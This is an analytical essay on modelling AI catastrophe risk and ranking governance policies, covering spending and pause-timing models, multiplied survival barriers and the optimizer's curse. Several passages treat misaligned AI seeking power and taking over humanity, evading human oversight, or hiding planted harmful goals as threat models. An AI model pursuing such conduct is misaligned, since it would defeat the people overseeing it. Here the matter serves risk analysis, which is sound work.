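Even if the forecasters learned to predict benchmark scores accurately, that would be weak evidence that they can predict the effect of a treaty. A person can do well on benchmarks by extending the trend in past scores, but an international halt to AI development has no trend to extend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple formula that extended the trend or one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula either.

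Forecasters also learn from seeing their mistakes, but they can't directly check a forecast of a policy's effect. The effect is the difference between what happens with the policy and what happens without it, and people see only one of these. If governments adopt the policy in the warning-incident example, there will likely be no catastrophe whether the risk is 12.5% or 19%, so the absence of one is little help in telling which risk was correct. To tell them apart reliably, a researcher would need to observe about 490 worlds with the policy and 490 without it.

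A good record on short-term questions does not show whose long-term estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. This may change when more questions resolve in 2030, but those will also mostly be about events and trends rather than the effects of policies.

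More forecasters would not solve the problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on estimating AI risk, discusses using language models to simulate experts, who are scarce. Earlier work found that such simulations can give coherent and plausible estimates for cybersecurity, but the problem of checking them against real outcomes remains unsolved. Coherence helps little here, because the misleading forecasts of 24% and 13% are coherent too. The workshop's participants considered human specialists the most valid source, but the virologists in the Active Site trial made the least accurate predictions of the success rates.

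Forecasters could build a more relevant record by predicting the results of policy experiments. If a regulator chose companies to audit at random, forecasters could predict how many more safety failures the audited companies would report, or fix, than the unaudited ones. A forecaster who did well on twenty such questions would deserve more trust on the next one. That record would be weaker evidence that the forecaster could predict a treaty's effect, which would depend on how rival governments behave over many years, but it would be better evidence than a record of predicting benchmark scores.

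## Models that calculate risk from time, spending and safety work

A researcher can write down how risk depends on something that a policy changes, such as money or time, and calculate the policy's effect from that. A forecaster who estimates the effect of a treaty directly has to produce the whole answer by judgment. The calculation still needs judgment for its inputs, but each input is a smaller question, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the answer changes.

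### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, models a country that has to choose how much of its income to spend on preventing extinction. It picks the amount x that maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here y is income, y − x is what is left to consume, and u is how much people value consuming it. δ(x) is the probability that AI kills everyone, V is the value of the rest of people's lives if it doesn't, and β discounts V because it comes later. AI development goes ahead however much the country spends, and the danger comes once, after ten years in the main case.

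Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. In the main case the risk starts at 1% and money can remove half of it, so no budget gets it below 0.5%. To set α, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on safety. He again assumes half.

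The argument for spending a lot can be made without the equations and without placing any value on future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is two decades away, Jones estimates that this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

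In the full model's main case, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations for each of three cases, drawing most inputs at random from ranges he chose.

| Case | Average best share of GDP | Simulations favouring at least 1% | Simulations favouring nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, no weight on future generations | 8.1% | 65% | 33% |
| Risk of 0–2%, modest weight on future generations | 18.4% | 84% | 15% |
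| Risk of 0–10%, no weight on future generations | 20.7% | 87% | 13% |

He therefore concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending in most scenarios. The 65% is a share of his simulations and depends on the ranges, so it is not the probability that the spending would be worthwhile.

### The number with the least evidence behind it

Some of the inputs have more evidence behind them than others. Government agencies publish figures for the value of a life. For the risk, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question. He cites no evidence for the effectiveness of spending, and in his simulations the fraction of removable risk eliminated by spending a year's GDP ranges from 0 to 99%.

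Solving his equation for different values of that fraction, with everything else as in the main case, gives these results:

| Removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | nothing |
| 15% | nothing |
| 20% | 7% of GDP |
| 50% | 16% of GDP |
| 90% | 11% of GDP |
| 99% | 7% of GDP |

The best budget goes from zero to 7% of GDP, about $2 trillion a year in the United States, as the fraction rises from 15% to 20%. Nobody today could tell those two values apart. The budget then shrinks at the bottom of the table, because less money is needed when spending is very effective. Learning that safety work is more effective than expected could therefore be a reason to spend more or less.

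The percentages also seem too high for a 1% risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Jones values the life that remains after ten years, with discounting, at about 120 years of consumption, so this reduction is worth only about 0.4 years' GDP. The equation appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of just one.

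Counting all ten years of cost makes the best budget zero in the main case. It stays at zero until the starting risk reaches about 2.4%, and most of the simulations with risks below 2% would favour spending nothing. The best budget rises to 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. At a 1% risk, adding the modest weight on future generations raises the best budget to about 5% of GDP. The paper is preliminary. Its conclusion holds for people who either share the researchers' median estimate of the risk or care somewhat about people not yet born. It does not hold for a selfish person who puts the risk at 1%, unless that person thinks safety spending is far more effective than Jones assumes.

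### How long to wait

A slowdown takes time as well as money, and people die during the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs those deaths against the reduction in risk from waiting. It considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching, so it is of little use for judging a ten-year slowdown, after which people can still launch.

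Bostrom's next model lets the world choose a date. The risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40, which a successful launch cuts to m₁, or 1/1,400. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19%. Launching immediately would give people 700 more years of life on average. Waiting would give them about 910, even though about a fifth of them would die before the launch. After 9.4 years, waiting one more year would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would lose their chance of a very long life, so there would be no further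 gain from waiting.

The speed of safety research matters a great deal here too. These are the results for the same 50% starting risk:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Bostrom finds that the longest waits are best for people who think the initial risk is very high, when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

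His other adjustments change the answer less. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Assuming that people are averse to gambling with their lives lengthens the wait somewhat.

The constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is a more serious problem. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by a factor of about three. With realistic death rates that rise as today's population ages, the best wait in the worked case is probably closer to 16 years than to 9.

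### Replies to the timing model

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom as mostly favouring rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so his objection is partly about the interests of existing people, which Bostrom's model is supposed to serve. A healthy 58-year-old in a rich country has well under a 2.5% chance of dying this year, so he has less reason to hurry than the model implies.

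The more common complaint is that the model ignores everyone who might live in the future. In a reply that appears to be his, in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agrees that it does and says he would not argue that this way of valuing outcomes is correct. The choice of what to value makes a large difference. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the best wait is about 38 years with the same 50% starting risk and the same rate of progress. The risk at launch is then just under 1%. Many voters and governments probably hold a view between these two, since they care about their grandchildren but rarely plan for people who will live in a thousand years.

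Binder had compared these two kinds of danger five years earlier in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors would rationally accept higher risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

Bostrom's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a new technique immediately halves the 50% risk in the worked case. The best wait for existing people falls from 9.4 years to 2.8, but the risk at launch stays at 19% because the whole improvement is used to launch sooner. For anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the technique achieves almost nothing except shortening the period in which other disasters could strike. A funder who expects developers to behave like this should put more money into rules about when they may launch and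 less into techniques that make launching safer.

### When the waiting happens

The worked case treats all years alike. Bostrom doubts that they are, because researchers can learn much more once they have the dangerous system to study. He divides the time after that point into weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally a long period in which risk barely falls. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists.

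A calculation with an invented rate shows how much the timing of a pause could matter. Suppose the risk is 50%, and falls by 10% a year before the system exists but at a rate of 80% a year immediately afterwards. Pausing for four years beforehand lowers the risk to 33%, while pausing for six months afterwards lowers it to 22%. If this is roughly right, a company that uses a six-month lead to pause just after building the system could do more good than a much longer treaty that ends before the system exists.

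In another version of Bostrom's model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it each time their safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results, which is not possible under an agreement with a fixed end date. The rule usually means launching within a year or two if the tests go well and waiting longer if they don't.

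Both models assume that whoever orders the pause can keep it going. According to Forethought, companies and countries would accumulate chips and better software during a long slowdown, so a race that followed the collapse of a deal would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed one. Suppose that the pause in the worked case has an 8% chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse leads to an immediate launch with a 60% risk. The best choice is then to launch after about 3.6 years, at a risk of 34%, because the deal might collapse during a longer wait. Preventing the collapse would be better still. Limits on the stock of chips would lower the 60% risk, which would justify waiting longer.

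Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work into military programmes or becoming permanent by accident, but his equations include none of them. He thinks most of these problems are avoided if a leading company uses its own lead to pause, partly because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban has a greater risk of becoming permanent.

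### Barriers that all have to fail

Another approach splits a catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI is an influential example. He estimated the chance that, by 2070:

- people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%)
- they have strong incentives to do so (80%)
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40%)
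- some misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways (65%)
- those systems go on to take power from nearly all of humanity (40%)
- this is an existential catastrophe (95%)

Each figure is the probability of a step if the earlier steps have happened. The product of these figures is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the ways humanity might survive. They describe four barriers, and humanity survives if any one of them holds. The percentages below are invented.

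| Barrier | How it would save humanity | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research on extremely powerful AI | 90% |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | 50% |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems | 60% |

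The chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 24%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that optimists would need unreasonable confidence in these survival stories to rule out a significant risk. Whether that is right depends on what counts as significant, because the risk would be just over 1% if each story had a two-thirds chance of coming true even after the others had failed.

The number of steps also affects the estimated risk. If each step has a 90% chance of happening, six steps give a 53% chance of catastrophe and twelve give 28%. An analyst who lists more things that would have to go wrong, and is a little unsure about each, will therefore report a lower risk for the same world than an analyst who leaves some out.

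For a policy that strengthens one barrier, the fall in risk is the change in that barrier's chance of failure multiplied by the chance that all the others fail:

| Policy | Risk afterwards | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban becomes 10 points less likely to fail (90% to 80%) | 21.6% | 2.7 points |
| Oversight becomes 10 points less likely to fail (60% to 50%) | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Alignment becomes 10 points less likely to fail (50% to 40%) | 19.4% | 4.9 points |

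Taking ten percentage points off a barrier's chance of failure reduces the risk of catastrophe most when that barrier is already the strongest. This is because a catastrophe happens only if every barrier fails. Cutting alignment's chance of failure from 50% to 40% reduces the risk by a fifth, while cutting a ban's from 90% to 80% reduces it by only a ninth. Work on a ban still does more good here if the same effort lowers its chance of failure by more than 1.8 times as many points.

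Policies aimed at different barriers also overlap. Strengthening both the ban and alignment lowers the risk by 7.0 points, less than the 7.6-point sum of their separate effects, because both policies would prevent some of the same catastrophes.

### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the barriers' chances of failure underestimates the risk if people estimate each chance separately and the barriers tend to fail together. If four barriers each have a 50% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

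Suppose that governments and companies are careful in half of all possible worlds, where each barrier fails 10% of the time, and careless in the other half, where each fails 90% of the time. Each barrier still has a 50% chance of failing overall. But all four fail in about 66% of the careless worlds and almost none of the careful ones, so the total risk is about 33%, more than five times the 6% risk if the barriers failed independently.

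Ignoring correlation also makes a new barrier look more useful than it is. If failures are independent, adding the fourth barrier to the other three halves the risk, from 12.5% to 6.25%. In the example with careful and careless worlds, it lowers the risk only from 36.5% to 32.8%, because when the other three barriers fail, the fourth usually fails too. A policy that made careless worlds less likely would do more, because it would strengthen every barrier.

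Cappelen and colleagues avoid this mistake in principle by estimating each barrier on the assumption that the previous ones have failed. That makes the correct figure for the fourth barrier in the example 90%, not 50%. But the person making the estimate has to notice that three failures are strong evidence of a careless world, and could easily keep thinking about the ordinary one.

A policy can also strengthen one barrier and weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using AI accidents to build support for a ban, but good oversight is meant to prevent accidents. Suppose a policy lowers oversight's chance of failure from 60% to 50%, but the ban's chance of failure rises from 80% to 96% because there are fewer accidents to alarm the public. The two changes cancel out exactly. An analyst who considered only oversight would expect the risk to fall by a sixth.

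Their definitions also make strategies hard to compare. A ban counts as a cultural plateau only if it protects humanity for thousands of years, so a ten-year slowdown would have to reduce risk by improving alignment and oversight. They count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom, which most people would call a misaligned takeover. Their estimate of the risk of destruction could therefore be much lower than Lifland's estimate of the risk of takeover, even if they agree about what will happen.

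### From safety work to safety

Lifland's supplement comes closest to connecting a governance strategy's inputs with its results. Plan A includes a million researcher-years of safety work, 5,000 times Plan D's 200. Plan A also reportedly provides 100 billion H100-equivalent-years of computing power for that work, 200,000 times Plan D's 500,000 (an H100 is a widely used AI chip). The chance of avoiding takeover is 25% under Plan D and 72% under Plan A.

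Lifland's figures for the two plans do not determine a single curve. If safety work, measured in researcher-years, explains the whole difference between the plans, all three curves below fit the figures. But they give very different results for a race with ten times as much safety work as Plan D.

| How the chance of avoiding takeover rises | With 2,000 researcher-years | Gain from 10 more researcher-years in Plan D |
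|---|---|---|
| By the same amount for each researcher-year | 25.1% | 0.0005 points |
| Each doubling of the work multiplies the odds by 1.18 | 37% | 0.2 points |
| Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the one before | 50% | 0.7 points |

A race with 2,000 researcher-years of safety work would do as well as Lifland's Plan B on the last curve, while only something on the scale of Plan A would help on the first. Greenblatt's advice to put most effort into Plans C and D makes much more sense on the last curve than on the first, although the two plans' overall figures are the same on both curves.

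The curves also leave out other differences between Plan A and Plan D. Under Plan A, research is public, governments can stop a dangerous training run, and AI capabilities grow more slowly. If these factors account for half of the 47-point difference, all the gains from additional safety work are roughly half as large as the curves show.

Any curve people use comes from judgment. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites can suggest how high the risk is, but it does not show how much the risk would fall with ten times as much work. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a co-author writes that many people would have years to work with roughly human-level AIs and would "(hopefully)" make progress on getting AI to reason well about philosophy. That hope is reasonable, but progress on an unsolved problem might depend on one good idea, which could come in the first year or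 not at all. In that case, we could infer little about the chance of success from a million researcher-years of work.

A survey of safety researchers could at least show how far their opinions differ. Each would estimate the risk of takeover given 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 researcher-years, with everything else about the plan held fixed. Companies could also test part of how risk changes with effort by planting a harmful goal in a small model and giving different teams a week, a month or six months to find and remove it. The results might not carry over to a superintelligence that was trying to hide its goals, but they would show whether extra months keep helping or soon stop helping.

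Lifland's figures can also supply the rate of progress that Bostrom's model needs. Takeoff lasts about five years longer under Plan A than under Plan D, and the risk of takeover is 28% instead of 75%, which is equivalent to the risk falling by about 18% a year. With that rate of progress and a 75% starting risk of death, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of nearly ten years. If only a third of takeovers killed everyone, the starting risk of death would be 25% and the best wait would be about four years. So someone could accept Bostrom's focus on existing people and still want a slowdown of several years, if they shared Lifland's estimates of the risk and of how much the extra time would reduce it.

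### Comparing a delay with a budget

These models are most useful for comparing different amounts of the same policy. If safety research makes any progress, a two-year delay lowers the risk at launch more than a one-year delay, provided that both delays hold. Likewise, spending 2% of GDP lowers it more than spending 1%. A model can then show roughly where another year or another billion dollars stops being worthwhile, and which input would have to change to move that point.

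Comparing different kinds of policy is much harder. Suppose a government can either spend 1% of GDP on safety for ten years or delay superintelligence by two years. Under Jones's main assumptions, the spending lowers the risk by about 3% of its starting level. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the delay lowers it by 19%, so the delay looks about six times as effective. But if the risk falls by less than 1.7% a year, the spending does more. The ranking depends on guesses about how much spending and delay each reduce the risk, and there is hardly any evidence for either guess.

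The two guesses depend on each other. A delay reduces risk mainly because researchers use the extra time, and they need salaries and computers. Money achieves more when there is time to spend it well. A model that included both policies would also need an estimate of how much more a year of delay achieves when the safety budget is larger, and nobody has measured that either.

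## Whether a ranking survives errors in the estimates

Lifland's estimate that Plan A beats Plan D by 47 points could be too high or too low. Even if he is equally likely to err in either direction, his figure for the top plan is probably too high, because overestimating a plan makes it more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that when someone always picks the option with the highest estimate, that option turns out worse than estimated on average.

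### Why the top-ranked plan tends to disappoint

Suppose three plans would each cut the risk of takeover by exactly 20 percentage points, and an analyst estimates each effect separately. Each estimate is right on average, but its error has a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 10 points of the true value. The highest of the three estimates averages 28.5 points. With ten such plans, the highest averages about 35. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the Smith and Winkler result behind these figures. When the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 85% of the standard deviation for three options and 154% for ten.

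Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers plans whose true effects differ. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, because the analyst picks the highest estimate, and its true effect is no larger than the best plan's. The gap between estimate and true effect is therefore at least as large for the chosen plan as for the best plan. For the best plan that gap averages zero, so on average the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as its true effect.

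The problem is smaller when the plans' true effects differ. The table shows three plans with evenly spaced true effects and an error of 10 points in each estimate.

| True gap between neighbouring plans | Average overestimate of the chosen plan | Chance that the chosen plan is the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.5 points | 33% |
| 10 points | 5.4 points | 73% |
| 20 points | 2.1 points | 92% |
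| 30 points | 0.7 points | 98% |

The overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Their original paper had 2.2 points in the second row because of a simulation error.

Lifland puts Plan A 22 points ahead of Plan B, its nearest rival in his table. If his errors are about 10 points, the curse hardly matters for that comparison. If they are about 20 points, the second row is the closer guide, and it gives an overestimate of around 11 points. If *AI 2040* kept each change to Plan A that seemed to help, the final version was also selected through many small comparisons that don't appear in the table of plans.

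When every estimate has the same error, an analyst should still choose the top-ranked plan but expect less from it than its estimate. The ranking becomes less trustworthy when some estimates are much more uncertain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half the estimates had an error of 50 lives per million dollars, and half had an error of 200. The highest estimate belonged to a charity with the larger error 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored those charities saved nearly twice as many lives. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which similarly found that the option with the top estimate can predictably be the wrong choice if reliability varies enough.

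AI governance plans probably do differ this much in how uncertain their estimated effects are. Domestic licensing has precedents in aviation and medicine, while nobody has ever carried out a verified slowdown of a general-purpose technology. A slowdown treaty can therefore rank first partly because so little is known about its effects.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected of the plan before estimating it. If both the prior and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the adjusted estimate is

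adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is how widely the true effects of such plans vary (their standard deviation) and e is the error in the estimate. A precise estimate keeps nearly all of its weight, and a very rough one ends up close to the prior mean.

Suppose governance plans cut takeover risk by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and Lifland's figures have an error of 25 points for Plan A and 8 for C+. The prior and the errors are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

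| | Plan A | Plan C+ |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain over Plan D | 47 points | 20 points |
| Error | 25 points | 8 points |
| Weight on the estimate | 26% | 78% |
| Adjusted gain | 23.5 points | 18.9 points |

Plan A remains ahead, but its lead falls from 27 points to under 5. This reverses the choice for a campaign that could raise either Plan A's chance of adoption by one point or C+'s by two. On the adjusted figures, the campaign should choose C+, which would avoid 0.38 points of risk, compared with 0.23 for Plan A. Someone could therefore believe that Plan A is the best plan and still decide to work on domestic regulation.

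This adjustment would be a mistake if Lifland had already made it. His figures are overall judgments, and he may have lowered his first guess for Plan A because grand plans often fail. Shrinking the result again would count the same doubt twice. titotal raises this problem about GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence rests mostly on one experiment. A full correction for the curse would then penalise deworming again for the same weakness. Lifland could settle this for his table by stating what he would have expected from an average governance proposal.

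### The prior is also a guess

GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for this kind of adjustment in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to ranking charities by rough calculations that give a wild guess the same weight as a well-tested figure. By that method, someone who guesses that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives should let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit to save the child.

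His clearest example compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating website favors beers with more reviews in a similar way, by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. The same formula would give the first restaurant about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

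Karnofsky admitted that the site had no formal justification for choosing ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred. He believed that its rankings had changed dramatically when it switched from a larger number. He thought the problem was worse for charities, because nobody knows whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities. Ben-Haim raises the same objection to Smith and Winkler's method, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

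A reader of Karnofsky's post showed how much a typical charity's expected cost per life saved depends on how widely charities differ in cost-effectiveness. The reader started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the expected cost for a typical charity is about $4,500 per life. If they differ only by a factor of ten, it is about $260.

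The comparison between Plan A and C+ is sensitive to the prior too. The errors below are still 25 and 8 points.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Plan A, adjusted | Plan C+, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 5 points | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| 15 points | 15 points | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| 15 points | 30 points | 33.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| 27 points | 15 points | 32.3 | 21.6 |

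C+ comes first in two rows, but by less than a point, so someone who wrongly chose Plan A in those cases would lose little. In the other rows, Plan A leads by about 5 to 14 points. Its first place is therefore fairly safe under these priors, but the size of its lead depends largely on them.

Leaving out the prior and taking the 47 literally means assuming that, before anyone made the estimate, a plan that cut risk by 70 points was as plausible as one that cut it by 7. Karnofsky rejected that assumption for charities, and it seems no better for treaties. But using a single prior for every plan is also doubtful. titotal points out that the weight on an estimate depends on the ratio of its error to the spread of true effects in its class, so a rougher estimate deserves no extra penalty if those effects vary proportionally more too. A worldwide slowdown could plausibly do much more good than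 a domestic law, or much more harm. If the prior has a standard deviation of 30 points for international plans and 15 for domestic ones, the adjusted gains are 33.9 for Plan A and 18.9 for C+.

Karnofsky preferred intuition to a formal prior when the inputs were very rough, because a formula leaves out most of what a person knows. He conceded that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want. As titotal notes, ranking by intuition is also subject to the optimiser's curse, because a gut feeling is still an estimate with errors in it. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord said that the objection applied to using unadjusted figures and not to the aim of maximising expected value. Ord also doubted that a normal curve suits every case. If a few options are enormously better than the rest, the formula shrinks their estimates too much. This is less of a concern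 for takeover risk, where there is a limit to how large a plan's effect can be.

Some statistical methods don't require choosing a prior by judgment. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections to the estimated value of a winning treatment and finds that none works best everywhere, but that cross-fitting does best when the treatments are similar. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to measure its effect. AI researchers could do the same by asking one group of forecasters to choose the best plan and a second group, who had not seen the first group's figures, to estimate its effect. The second group's chance errors would not have affected the choice, though both groups might still share a mistake from reading the same scenarios.

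Another approach estimates the prior from the estimates themselves. Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did a similar paper a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post. Lifland's table shows why this is difficult with few plans. The gains over Plan D are 47, 25, 20 and 15 points, which average about 27 and have a standard deviation of 14. If each figure had an independent error of 20 points, the errors alone would usually produce a wider spread than that. The method's best estimate would then be that all four plans are equally good. This is hard to believe of plans that range from a month's delay by one company to a treaty lasting years, so the errors must be either smaller than 20 points or shared across the plans.

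### Errors that the plans share

An analyst who is too pessimistic about alignment will give too low a chance of avoiding takeover under every plan. The levels will all be wrong, but much of the mistake disappears on subtracting one plan from another. If two estimates each have an error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together), the error in the difference is

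σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose one plan appears to be 10 points better than another and each figure has an error of 20 points. The chance that the leader is truly better is as follows, if nothing else is known about the two plans:

| Correlation between the errors | Error in the difference | Chance that the leader is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 points | 64% |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 69% |
| 0.8 | 13 points | 79% |
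| 0.95 | 6 points | 94% |

*AI 2040* shows some sign of this pattern, since Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree greatly about how safe Plans C and D are but roughly agree about the gap between them. The pattern fails for Plan A because they nearly agree on how safe it is, so an error in the estimate for Plan D changes Plan A's advantage over D by the same amount. The fact that shared errors cancel is therefore a better reason to trust comparisons between neighbouring plans than to trust the 47-point gap between Plans A and D.

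Shared errors also weaken the optimizer's curse. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 10 points. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three quarters of the time, and the winner's estimate is 5 points too high on average. If the errors are identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's estimate is right on average.

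The adjustment for Plan A and C+ treated their errors as unrelated, but both gains come from subtracting the same 25% for Plan D. If the correct figure for D were 30%, the gains would be 42 and 15 points, and the 27-point gap would be unchanged. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the same prior gives 23.6 points for Plan A and 14.1 for C+, a gap of 9.5 instead of under 5. The estimate for C+ falls because Plan A's surprisingly high figure suggests that the shared error is upwards, so C+'s 20 points are probably too high as well.

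Errors that analysts share, however, make averaging their estimates less useful. If five analysts each estimate the same plan with an independent error of 20 points, their average has an error of about 9. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of about 18, which is hardly better than asking one analyst. Karnofsky put more weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of argument. If we already have one estimate from *AI 2040*'s authors, an estimate from someone who has never worked with them could therefore be more useful than four more of theirs.

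### Testing the ranking

An analyst can test a ranking without knowing the exact errors by changing the inputs and checking whether the order changes. For example, in the invented comparison of a slowdown with domestic regulation, the slowdown gains more if alignment is hard and loses a little if it is easy. With the central values below, the slowdown leads by 8.2 points. Each range covers values that a person might settle on after much more study.

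The simplest check is to vary one input at a time and keep the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Slowdown's lead across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that alignment is hard | 40% | 10% to 80% | −0.2 to 19.4 points |
| Slowdown's gain if hard | 35 points | 5 to 55 | −3.8 to 16.2 points |
| Regulation's gain if hard | 10 points | 0 to 20 | 12.2 to 4.2 points |
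| Slowdown's loss if easy | 3 points | 0 to 15 | 10 to 1 points |

Only the first two inputs can reverse the order, so it is more useful to study whether the slowdown would work and how hard alignment is than to make fine adjustments to the estimate for regulation.

Changing one input at a time can make a ranking look more robust than it is. The slowdown still leads by 4 points if only the credence falls to 25%, or if only the slowdown's loss rises to 10 points. If both happen, regulation leads by 1.25 points.

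A simulation tests such combinations by drawing all the inputs at random many times and ranking the plans in each draw. If every value within a range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the slowdown ranks first in about 64% of draws and leads by about 5 points on average. This average lead is smaller than the 8.2-point central estimate mainly because the ranges extend further in the direction unfavorable to the slowdown. For example, its loss can be up to 12 points above the central value but only 3 points below it.

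The 64% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, as Jones's percentages did. If the credence ranged from 30% to 80%, the slowdown would rank first in about 75% of draws. Changing that range to 10% to 30%, and leaving the others alone, would reduce the share to only about 35%. Drawing the inputs independently may also be wrong. If alignment turns out to be hard because it needs decades of research, a high credence should often go with a small gain from a short slowdown, and a simulation that ignores this will include too many draws in which the slowdown has a very large effect.

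Counting how often a plan ranks first also hides how much it wins or loses by. Suppose a plan beats its only rival by 1 point in 60% of draws and loses by 10 points in the other 40%. It ranks first more often, but it is 3.4 points worse on average. An analyst should therefore report the average lead beside the count.

The last check is to solve for the input values that reverse the order. With the other inputs at their central values, regulation overtakes the slowdown if:

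- the credence that alignment is hard is below about 11%
- the slowdown gains less than 14.5 points if alignment is hard
- regulation gains more than 30.5 points if alignment is hard
- the slowdown loses more than about 16.7 points if alignment is easy

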